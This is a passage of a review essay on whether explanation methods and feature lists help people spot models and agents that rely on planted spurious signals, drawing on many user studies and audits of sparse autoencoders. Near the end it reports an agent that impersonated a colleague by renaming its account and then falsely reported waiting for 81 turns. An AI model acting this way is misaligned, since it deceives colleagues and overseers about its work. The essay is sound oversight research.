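spurious score = P(model picks class j once the signal is added | it did not pick j before)

Here j is the class whose images carried the signal in training. If adding the tag moves 90 out of 100 X-rays into the "before puberty" class, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

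They then drew maps of the important pixels with four gradient-based attribution methods. A gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. They compared pairs of maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Maps compared | What a high value means |
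|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Flawed model's map of a picture with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal | The map reveals the flaw |
| Cause for concern | Flawed and sound models' maps of pictures without the signal | Nothing warns a reviewer who has no picture with the signal |
| False alarm | Sound and flawed models' maps of pictures with the signal | The sound model looks flawed |

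With the tag, the known-signal measure ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the task and method, and the stripes gave similar results. With the blur it ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, although these models depended on their signal just as heavily. (One table in the paper's appendix gives much higher values for the blur on hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92. The paper doesn't explain the conflict, but its text treats the blur as hard to detect throughout.)

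The false alarms are more troubling. A variant of that measure compares the sound model's map with the ideal map for a flawed model. Each cell in the table below shows how similar two maps are to one that marks only the tag, first the flawed model's map and then the sound model's.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
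| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A method that separated the models well would have a high number followed by one close to zero. Instead, the maps highlighted the tag even when the model wasn't using it, and with the plain gradient on dogs, the sound model looked slightly more suspicious than the flawed one. Guided backpropagation was best at revealing the tag but also raised the strongest false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that maps from such methods stay the same when the network's upper layers change, which suggests that the maps partly depict the picture itself. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, which did separate flawed agents from sound ones, tests influence more directly.

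The paper also concludes that the maps don't reveal a flaw on pictures without the signal, though its figures support this less clearly. For the tag, three of the four methods had cause-for-concern values between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule, so the flawed and sound models' maps did differ. But two sound models trained separately may also have different maps, and a reviewer normally has no sound model to compare against. Either way, to confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, the analyst has to generate explanations for pictures that contain it, as the paper advises.

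### When nobody thought to list the tag

One experiment in the same paper comes closer to a ranked list of named features. It used TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that a person has defined with example pictures. A radiologist marked the concepts, which were the joints and bones that doctors inspect when they judge a child's development. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the flawed model relied on it, but adding the blur did not reveal that flaw. With only the anatomical concepts, statistical tests did not distinguish the flawed models from the sound ones, though TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the pixel maps.

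A reviewer with the anatomical list would therefore have seen a reasonable ranking of finger joints and wrist bones, even though the model was using the hospital's tag. The list could have shown the tag only if somebody had already suspected it and added it. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

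More recent methods do better at finding signals that nobody has named. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the stretches of audio that best explained each decision by a sound-recognition program. They had several audio models describe these stretches in words, then used a language model to list the descriptions that kept recurring, for a person to read. The method reliably exposed planted shortcuts, such as a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. However, laughter is easy to put into words. A faint hum from one brand of microphone would be a much harder test, and more like the blurred background.

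*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested whether concept scores track a flaw as it grows. The researchers trained image models with a planted shortcut at four rates. As a model leaned more on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean pictures fell, and the scores of the real concepts should have fallen too. They did with the paper's own method, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two sets of pictures. Three variants of a rival method didn't track the change reliably. Four rates are very few for estimating a correlation. A feature list that shows only the ranking would also miss the change if all the real concepts lost influence together, because their order would stay the same.

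*UNMASK* (2026), a method for models that classify text, starts with a simple screen. It counts how often the model gives the answer associated with a cue in training examples where the cue is present but the correct answer contradicts it. If this happens significantly more often than when the cue is absent, the cue is then tested causally with altered examples. For the delivery robot, an analyst would check whether it stops at wrong addresses with red doors more often than at other wrong addresses. This takes little effort, but it requires some wrong addresses with red doors.

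All these tests assume an honest explanation, and Adebayo and colleagues note that several teams have shown that people can manipulate explanations to mislead.

### Do an agent's top features matter to its success?

An attribution for an agent describes single actions, while an operator cares about how the whole round turns out. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, examined how well the two agree. SHAP is a widely used set of methods for estimating Shapley values. The team trained agents on six simulated tasks, one of which was landing a craft on the moon, while the others were moving robots with different bodies. Each agent controlled several engines or joints at once, so the researchers needed one score per feature across all of them:

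importance of feature j = (1/A) Σₐ (average of |φⱼₐ|) / σₐ

A is the number of engines or joints, φⱼₐ is feature j's Shapley value for engine or joint a, and the average runs over 1,000 recorded moments. Dividing by σₐ, the standard deviation of the commands to a, keeps the engine or joint with the largest range of commands from dominating. The researchers then replaced one feature at a time with its average value, ran the agent for 100 episodes and compared the agent's performance with the feature's importance.

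| Task | Correlation between importance and performance without the feature |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | −0.69 |
| Four-legged ant | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.53 |
| One-legged hopper | −0.04 |

A strongly negative correlation means that the agent did worst without the highest-ranked features, as it should if the ranking is useful. The ranking worked well for the swimmer and the lander but was almost uninformative for the hopper, which failed whichever feature the researchers removed. Even in tasks with a reasonable correlation, removing certain low-ranked features made the robot fall over or ended the episode early. Removing several features together often ruined performance, even though each had seemed dispensable alone. Poor estimation is an unlikely cause, since the SHAP values were fairly stable even when the researchers used only a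 handful of examples to fill in hidden features.

Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that the ranking fails where a small error can't be undone. Unlike a swimmer, a hopper can fall, and so can a delivery robot at a kerb, where a feature with a low average score may be needed to keep it upright. The test is somewhat harsh because the agents had never learned to work without any of their features. When the researchers trained new hoppers with one feature missing from the start, most recovered much of the lost performance. The agents also had no planted flaws, so the study tests whether the ranking reflects what the agent needs, not whether it would expose a spurious signal.

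### Looking for the situation instead of the feature

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, gave up the overall ranking and searched for moments at which a spurious correlation does damage. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the critical states, which are situations the agent values at least as highly as any it could move to next. They usually come just before a large reward.
2. Force one feature to a different value, so that it no longer goes together with the others, and keep the altered situation if the agent has rarely or never met it.
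3. Run the agent from there for a few steps.
4. Run alternative policies that learned to do the task without certain features. Flag the state if the agent fails and one of these succeeds.

The comparison in step 4 is needed because the change may have made the task impossible for any policy. If a policy without access to the suspect feature performs well after the change, the task was still possible, and the agent probably failed because it depended on that feature.

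In one test, a simulated taxi had learned to work out a passenger's destination from a description of the passenger, because the two usually matched. ReCCoVER flagged four of 16 critical states, all with the taxi about to drop someone off. It flagged none where the taxi was picking someone up, since the destination doesn't matter then. In the other, a car had learned to follow the vehicle ahead and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged one of two critical states, in which the car followed the vehicle ahead through a red light. After the researchers retrained the agents to use the right features in the affected situations, the method flagged nothing.

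The traffic example shows a weakness of any single list for the whole agent. The car needs to watch the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it, so "vehicle ahead" belongs near the top. The car should disregard it only at a red light. An operator could therefore approve that entry for good reasons and still release a car that follows others through red lights.

The test worlds were tiny, with five or six features, and Gajcin and Dusparic call the work exploratory. They chose by hand which sets of features the alternative policies could use, four for the taxi and three for the car, and the right set was among them. The delivery robot's 40 features would produce far too many sets to try them all. The method also checks only states the agent values highly, so it could miss a dangerous moment on an ordinary street.

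### Plausible labels from networks that learned nothing

If the features on the list come from a sparse autoencoder, we first need to know whether they are real parts of how the network works. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose internal weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then labelled the features, and the researchers scored each label by how well it predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar to those from trained models. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones.

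A random network may preserve structure that is already in the text. A feature that is active on one particular word can therefore get an accurate label even if the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features from the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in the later layers. For the refund agent, a random network could also produce a feature with a label as simple as "customer's surname".

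Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into rows of 100 numbers and tested whether four autoencoder designs could recover them. When some features were far more common than others, as in real networks, three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. All four still reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, which looks respectable. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. These designs would tend to miss a rare trigger such as the green sign of a chemist's shop, and it would then never reach the ranking stage.

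The team also tested autoencoders on real language models, with some parts fixed at random values. The version that came closest to normal performance gave each feature a random direction and let training turn it by no more than about 37 degrees. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and it did as well at editing facts inside the model. That version could still learn something, so its results don't show that purely random features are as good. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell from just over 0.7 to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the autoencoders themselves.

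A standard benchmark that seems suited to testing the feature check can rank autoencoders wrongly. It trains a deliberately biased classifier, deletes the autoencoder features most associated with the spurious signal, and measures how much of the bias disappears. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tried it on artificial data with an ideal autoencoder that contained exactly the right features. The benchmark ranked this autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. When it deleted 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to score worse. Chanin also cites a finding that only about 30 per cent of features recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, so an operator might see a noticeably different list after retraining.

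A feature's sensible-sounding label is therefore weak evidence that an agent depends on what the label names. A good average score for the whole autoencoder doesn't replace testing that feature by altering it.

### Simulated reviewers

A flaw can leave a trace too faint or scattered to be useful. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measure this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* with SimEvals, which replace the human reviewer with a program. The program learns from examples that pair the information a participant would see with the correct answers, then judges new cases. If it does badly, the explanation probably contains little that a person could use.

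One test used models that identify dog breeds, some of them trained on randomly mislabelled pictures. A simulated reviewer that saw the pictures and the models' predictions detected the problem with over 95 per cent accuracy. Another that saw the pictures and saliency maps was right 50 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. No simulated reviewer received both predictions and maps, so the test doesn't strictly prove that the maps add nothing, but they could have added very little to an accuracy already above 95 per cent. Chen and colleagues wanted to repeat the test with spurious correlations, the flaw that matters most for a feature check, but couldn't recreate the original ones because the code was unavailable.

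SHAP scores did much better on a different fault. The models predicted people's incomes, and some were trained on data in which the average age had been filled in for a group of high earners. The simulated reviewer needed many explained predictions to detect this reliably. It was right 63 per cent of the time with one per model, 84 per cent with ten and almost 100 per cent with 100. In another test, the reviewer had to say whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. SHAP scores hardly helped, raising accuracy from 60 per cent with no explanation to 65 per cent. Likewise, an operator can't tell from a high score for "height of the kerb" whether the robot slows down or speeds up for a high kerb.

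The simulated reviewer has a large advantage over an operator because it trains on many examples of one fault and then checks only for that fault. People find even that task harder. In a study by Chen and colleagues, participants who saw plots of 1,000 SHAP explanations per model for the age fault were right 67 per cent of the time, while the program made no mistakes. The participants had practised on 15 examples and knew that some of the models were faulty. An operator about to send out a robot may have had no practice and no reason to expect a fault. A simulation can't show whether that operator would notice door colour on the list, or hold the robot back after noticing it.

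## Experiments in which people try to identify a flawed agent or model

Researchers have also tested whether real people notice an odd feature and act on it. The best-known experiment, from which much of the later work started, used a deliberately bad image classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, which they picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it classified the animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

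The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then showed the same photographs with explanations that marked the parts of each picture that led to the answer, and asked the same questions again. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

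These figures are weaker evidence for the feature check than they appear. Seventeen students did not trust the classifier even before they saw any explanation, and its two visible mistakes gave them a reason not to. The experiment included no sound classifier, so a student who distrusted everything would have looked like a perfect reviewer. The totals also mean that at least one student mentioned the background and trusted the classifier anyway.

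Asking people the same question before and after an explanation may itself suggest that they should change their answer. A placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no useful information, can show how large that effect is. Kolter and co-authors (2020) used one in a large experiment on decision-making and found that real feature attributions helped only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions. None of the before-and-after experiments described here had a placebo group.

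### Lists of words

In two other experiments, Ribeiro and his co-authors used explanations much closer to a feature list. A program sorted messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The program was right on only 57.3 per cent of a new collection of web pages about religion. A second version, trained without many such words, did worse on the held-out messages (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69 per cent).

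The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them which version would do better in the real world. Each person saw at most six messages, with up to six influential words for each version. In all four variants of the experiment, each with 100 people, participants were good at choosing the better version, even though the worse one had higher test scores. They did much better when a program picked messages that together covered the most important words than when the messages were chosen at random, so the choice of situations also affects what the reader can find.

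In the other experiment, people saw only the worse version and marked words that it should stop using. Ten people each marked words, and the researchers retrained the program once for each of them. They showed each retrained program to five new people and repeated the marking and retraining, which gave 250 programs after three rounds. Accuracy on the religious web pages improved, although the participants didn't know those pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. People largely agreed on which words to remove. With well-chosen messages, they removed about 200 words on average, and 174 of these were picked by at least half of the users.

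This is encouraging for the feature check, because people with no training in machine learning could pick out the items on a list that made no sense. But their task was easier than an operator's. They were asked to remove words, so they knew that some didn't belong, and they never had to decide whether the program was fit for use. Deleting a useful word by mistake also does little harm when hundreds of others remain, whereas rejecting a sound delivery robot stops its deliveries.

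### Choosing between a sound and a flawed agent

In the first of these experiments with agents, Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students two videos of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. One video showed an agent that relied on the planted hint pixels, and the other a sound agent. From the plain videos, 11 students (35.5 per cent) thought the sound agent had the more robust strategy, 15 chose the flawed one and 5 couldn't tell. With saliency maps added to the same videos, 18 (58.1 per cent) chose the sound agent, 8 chose the flawed one and 5 couldn't tell.

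After seeing the maps, 21 students answered that the flawed agent mainly used the hint pixels. Only 18 preferred the sound agent, so at least three identified the flaw but still didn't prefer the sound agent. Other students still answered that the flawed agent used the ball, because the maps highlighted both the ball and the hint pixels in some frames. An operator could have similar difficulty with a robot that relies on door colour as well as several sensible features.

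Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, set a harder task with the game Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship sideways and shoots at descending aliens. They needed a flaw that people couldn't notice by watching the agent play, and their first attempts failed. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. They then hid the agent's own ship from it. After long training, this agent scored almost as well as the agent without the flaw.

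Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had a faulty sensor, and asked which one it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. The participants then studied ten screenshots from each agent in random order. Beside each screenshot was a counterfactual, a changed picture meant to show a situation in which the agent would act differently. A third picture highlighted the changes. Half the participants saw counterfactuals generated by a neural network, and the other half saw the nearest match from 25 million real frames of the game. Everyone then answered the original questions again.

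| Which agent is faulty? | Generated pictures: before | After | Real frames: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Wrong | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Correct answers rose from 57 to 90 per cent with the generated pictures, and 60 per cent of participants also named the exact flaw. With the real frames, correct answers fell from 63 to 47 per cent, and only 17 per cent named the flaw, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. The number of wrong answers in this group didn't change, so the net effect was to make people less sure. One passage in the paper says that both kinds of picture helped significantly, but the table shows a fall for the real frames, and a later passage describes that fall as not statistically significant.

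The real frames confused people because even the nearest match could be very different from the screenshot, with many aliens added or removed. The ship had also moved in some frames, which hid the flaw, whereas it never moved in the generated pictures for the flawed agent.

The generated pictures may not have been accurate explanations. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed pictures from the same method back to the two Space Invaders agents, which took the intended new action only 17 or 18 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the pictures still exposed the flaw because the method leaves irrelevant objects unchanged. If so, the method is well suited to finding an object that the agent can't see but may be much less useful for other flaws. Olson and colleagues had also adjusted the method for the flawed agent to make the changes easy to see, which may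 have helped people tell the two agents apart.

### A chart that resembles a feature list

For each screenshot, participants ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Before giving their final answers, they saw a chart of how often they had ticked each of the four objects for each agent. The chart is close to a feature list, and several participants found it persuasive. One wrote that the bar graph "influenced it the most". Another had suspected that one agent couldn't see the barriers, but dropped the idea because the chart showed ticks for the barriers on almost every screenshot. In pilot studies, people felt overwhelmed if they could go back to the screenshots or videos, so the final version showed only the chart at this stage.

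The chart had a row for every object, including any the agent ignored, so a low count for the ship was easy to see. This supports printing the scores of all the features a job requires.

But the participants made the counts themselves by judging 20 screenshots, while an operator gets scores from a program. The experiment doesn't show whether people would find a ready-made chart as convincing or understand it as well.

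### Judging one model at a time

An operator usually has one agent to approve or reject, with no sound agent to compare it with. Two experiments come closer to this situation. In Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list acted as quality testers at a company selling image classifiers. More than 80 per cent reported some experience with machine learning. The classifiers sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds, and one had learned to rely on the background. In its training pictures, all the beagles were in a canyon and all the Chihuahuas in front of a blue sky. The researchers tested it on pictures with the same backgrounds, so its answers showed little sign of the flaw.

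The testers saw photographs, the classifier's answers and saliency maps. They then rated whether the classifier was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows their average ratings.

| Type of saliency map | Sound classifier | Classifier that relies on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

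With each type of map, most testers said the flawed classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Some still recommended selling the classifier. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, in the order of the table. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the testers were uncertain and did not convincingly reject the classifier.

That conclusion seems slightly too harsh for two of the methods. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the flawed classifier averaged at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one, and a median of 2 means testers leaned against selling it. If they had been forced to answer yes or no, many would probably have said no. But with integrated gradients, the flawed classifier averaged slightly higher than the sound one. A tester given these maps can see that something looks wrong and still have no useful basis for a decision.

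The testers were much firmer when a classifier gave wrong answers. One trained on scrambled labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, and people mostly explained their ratings by pointing to the wrong breeds, not to the maps. The researchers caution that this may be because dog breeds are familiar, and people might behave differently in a subject they don't know. But someone checking an agent's features may have no wrong answers to go on, so they would have to give door colour more weight than the delivery robot's good test record.

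### Does it help to know what to look for?

The same lead author and a partly different team varied this directly in 2022, alongside the computational tests of planted tags, stripes and blurs. Adebayo and colleagues randomly divided 200 participants into two groups and warned only one of them about possible spurious signals. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, again from 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw scores for named concepts from TCAV, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the answer, and some saw only the classifier's answers. These were the median ratings:

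| What participants saw | No warning: sound | No warning: flawed | Warning: sound | Warning: flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed classifier. Each explanation did lower its median rating from 4 to 3, which moved people from recommending it to being neutral. In a real feature check, people with this kind of doubt could easily still give their approval.

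With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected the flawed classifier. This row is the most relevant to a feature check because TCAV assigns scores to named concepts, much as a feature list does. But the warning also lowered the median for the sound classifier by one point, so the gap between the two classifiers stayed the same. In signal detection terms, the warning seems to have changed the criterion more than the sensitivity, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. If that is right, operators who are warned would catch more flawed agents but also hold back more sound ones.

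A warning alone did not help. People who were warned but saw only the answers gave the flawed classifier a higher median rating than the sound one.

### Why the results differ so much

Participants in the Space Invaders experiment knew that exactly one of two agents had a fault and chose from four possible faults, so there were only eight possible answers. The people who rated dog classifiers without a warning had to decide whether anything was wrong at all, and the fault could have been almost anything, which is usually the situation an operator is in.

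People probably also find a flawed agent more easily when they can compare it with a sound one. Someone who sees the ship move in one agent's pictures but never in the other's can spot the difference without knowing what is normal. The dog-breed testers also rated sound classifiers, but in separate questions, so they had to rely on their own standard from one question to the next. None of these experiments compared a group that saw explanations in pairs with a group that saw the same explanations one at a time, so the size of this effect is unknown.

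The evidence is better on how visible the flaw must be. The two groups in the Space Invaders experiment had the same agents, warning and chart at the end, but saw different pictures. In one group 27 people found the faulty agent, compared with 14 in the other. Snow, hint pixels and the word "Posting" are also easy to recognise once an explanation points to them, unlike a slight blur in the background or an entry such as "input 17". Feature names that an operator can understand may therefore matter as much as the ranking itself.

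Finally, the experiments asked people to do different things, and saying what an agent relies on is easier than deciding that it shouldn't be used. Twenty-five of the 27 graduate students mentioned the snow, and most of the dog-breed testers saw that the maps were wrong, but a decision to reject also requires confidence that the odd feature matters. A study that counts only how many people name the feature will make the check look more effective than one that counts how many refuse to use the agent.

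### Why a choice between two agents is easier

In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) distinguish between accepting or rejecting one agent, choosing the better of two, and ranking several. They point out that a person choosing between two agents will be right half the time by guessing. A person with some skill will also do better with a pair than with a single agent, and signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much better.

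Suppose that every feature list gives the reviewer a certain level of suspicion. For sound agents this varies around 0, and for flawed agents it varies around d′, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With a pair, the reviewer simply picks the more suspicious list. The difference between the two levels averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so the share of correct choices is

P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2)

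where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

With a single agent, the reviewer has to decide how much suspicion is too much. If that threshold produces a false alarm rate f, the detection rate is

P(detect) = Φ(d′ + z(f))

where z is the conversion used earlier for d′ and the criterion. The table applies these formulas to the experiments with pairs of agents, after splitting the "can't tell" answers equally between right and wrong.

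| Experiment, after the explanations | Correct with a pair | d′ | Flawed agents detected at 10% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues, generated pictures | 92% | 1.96 | 75% | 62% |
| Greydanus and colleagues, saliency maps | 66% | 0.59 | 24% | 15% |
| Olson and colleagues, real frames | 58% | 0.30 | 16% | 9% |

The best result still looks useful, but it falls from about nine in ten to three in four, or fewer if the company can tolerate only a few false alarms. With the saliency maps, which seemed to help most students, a single reviewer would catch only about a quarter of flawed agents.

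These are rough estimates. Each person made only one choice after the explanations, so d′ describes the group, not any one reviewer. The formulas also assume that a reviewer working alone has a steady threshold, which takes experience with the feature lists of sound agents. An operator who has seen only two or three lists may do worse. But a short list of well-named features could be easier to judge than pictures from a game.

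The participants also knew that half the agents were flawed, which will rarely be true at work. Suppose two agents in 100 are flawed, and an operator rejects 75 per cent of the flawed agents and 10 per cent of the sound ones. On average, the operator would reject 1.5 flawed agents and 9.8 sound ones, so about seven of every eight rejections would be mistakes. After a few such mistakes, the operator might reasonably start to ignore their own doubts.

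A company could make the task easier by showing the new robot's list of important features next to a trusted robot's. But if both robots learned on the same streets with the same red doors, both lists would probably include door colour, so it would look normal.

### Small differences between agents

Dodge and colleagues also tested how fine a distinction people can make between agents. Ten participants had up to two hours to rank six agents that played a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which a player needs four in a row on a nine-by-four board to win. The researchers trained one agent and made five "mutants" by adding random noise to one layer of its network, choosing mutants that were spread fairly evenly in quality. In a tournament, the best agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games and the worst won 503. Participants could watch games, study three kinds of chart showing how the agent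 rated each possible move, and fill in a structured review after each game.

Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. On average, participants placed 2.9 agents correctly, whereas a random order would place one. Seven placed the best agent correctly and seven the worst, but only three placed the third-best correctly and three the fourth-best. Most mistakes were off by one place. Dodge and colleagues borrow the term "resolution" from microscopy for the smallest difference that an explanation lets people see. By analogy, low resolution would be enough to notice door colour at the top of the delivery robot's list, but noticing a slightly raised score in fifth place would require high resolution.

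Most of the people who did best watched many games. Four participants who watched more games and spent less time on each placed 4.25 agents correctly on average, while five who studied fewer games closely averaged 2. One of the two perfect rankings came from a person who watched 34 games, and the weaker agent won about a quarter of them. With so few participants, this could be chance, and nobody did the task without explanations. Still, the results suggest that some of the success came from watching the agents play, which someone who reads only a feature list can't do. The mutants were also worse players, unlike the flawed agents that a feature check is meant to catch.

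### Knowing the features and choosing the agent

Huber and colleagues tested whether people who understand an agent's priorities can also choose the right agent for a job. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One earned the most for eating ghosts while they were blue and harmless, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one earned points for staying alive. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw five situations from each agent and, from a list of six objects, picked up to two that they thought mattered most to its strategy.

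People who saw no counterfactual pictures identified the key object for an average of 0.8 of the three agents. Those who saw pictures made with the method of Olson and colleagues averaged 1.18, and those who saw pictures from an improved method averaged 1.65. Each group had between 23 and 30 people after exclusions. The improved pictures helped people identify the key objects, but the average was still only a little more than half of the maximum.

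The participants then chose between pairs of these agents, picking which should play on their behalf to score more points and which to survive longer. They could see their earlier descriptions of both agents, along with the same situations and pictures. Neither kind of counterfactual significantly improved their choices.

Huber and colleagues think the participants didn't know the game well enough to judge which strategy suited each goal. An aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more. Similarly, the operator of a delivery robot may see nothing odd in its feature list and correctly read that it gives most weight to pedestrians, yet still not know whether it will cross a busy square safely or wait at the edge until its battery runs out.

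## Experiments with language-model agents

Agents that run on language models are harder to summarise than Pacman players or image classifiers. Their actions are long texts and tool calls (instructions to other programs, such as a web browser or a payment system). The refund agent, for example, might read a complaint, look up the order, consult the returns policy, draft a reply and pay the customer. There are also far more features to choose from. The delivery robot had 40, but a sparse autoencoder can supply hundreds of thousands for a language model.

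An error can enter such a long record some time before anything visibly fails. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of these no agent acted on it. One agent they describe had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A feature list for that agent might have included "colleague's name" and "unanswered message", neither of which would have looked odd.

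### Hypotheses that experts liked

The closest test of feature lists for such agents is Yan and colleagues' analysis of Diplomacy games. Two training runs produced 6,400 games, each with a record of about 50,000 tokens, and most of the analysis used 900 games from the run in which the agent improved. The researchers turned the features of this text that changed most during training into hypotheses, for example that agents increasingly issue ultimatums. Each hypothesis was based on either a single feature or a group of features with similar descriptions. For comparison, other language models summarised the games in stages and proposed their own hypotheses.

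Three developers of the game environment rated 54 of these hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They answered yes or no on whether each one helped them understand how the agent had changed and whether they could apply it clearly to new examples. For grouped features, 85 per cent of the answers on helpfulness were yes.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped people tell which of two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, came later. Each of 32 volunteers was supposed to judge five pairs, first without help and then with a hypothesis. The researchers collected 277 answers in all. Language models also did a version of this task.

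| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Helped language models | Helped people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models' summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The developers gave their highest ratings to the hypotheses that helped least in use. (The "helped language models" column counts statistically significant gains. All the examples that the paper prints for summaries and single features fall short of significance, so those two counts are hard to check.)

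Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The best grouped feature, which concerned phrases such as "my territory" and "your domain", raised this by 52 points to 100 per cent. The worst, which concerned diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points. Among the hypotheses written by language models, one about a growing focus on attacking Germany raised accuracy by 41 points, while one about fewer struggles with the game's controls lowered it by 48 points, to zero.

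These figures rest on very few answers. About half of the 277 answers came with a hypothesis, or roughly eight for each of the 18 hypotheses. Someone who guesses on eight questions will get at least six right or at least six wrong 29 per cent of the time, so luck alone would produce about five results that extreme among 18 hypotheses, compared with the eleven observed. Some of the effects are probably real, but the figure for any one hypothesis could easily be wrong, especially as each used only five pairs of excerpts.

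Several of the excerpts about foreign languages contained no foreign language, because the features are so rarely active. That would explain why a hypothesis didn't help, but a person who finds no sign of the behaviour should still be right about half the time by guessing. Perhaps the volunteers mistook something else for the behaviour. The grouped features for garbled text and tool errors, two faults a supervisor would particularly want to know about, also lowered accuracy, by 19 and 23 points.

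The volunteers' task differs from a feature check because they had to recognise a behaviour in a text, not judge whether it belonged there. The developers' ratings are closer to an operator's impression that a list is informative, which is evidently a poor predictor of whether the list will help.

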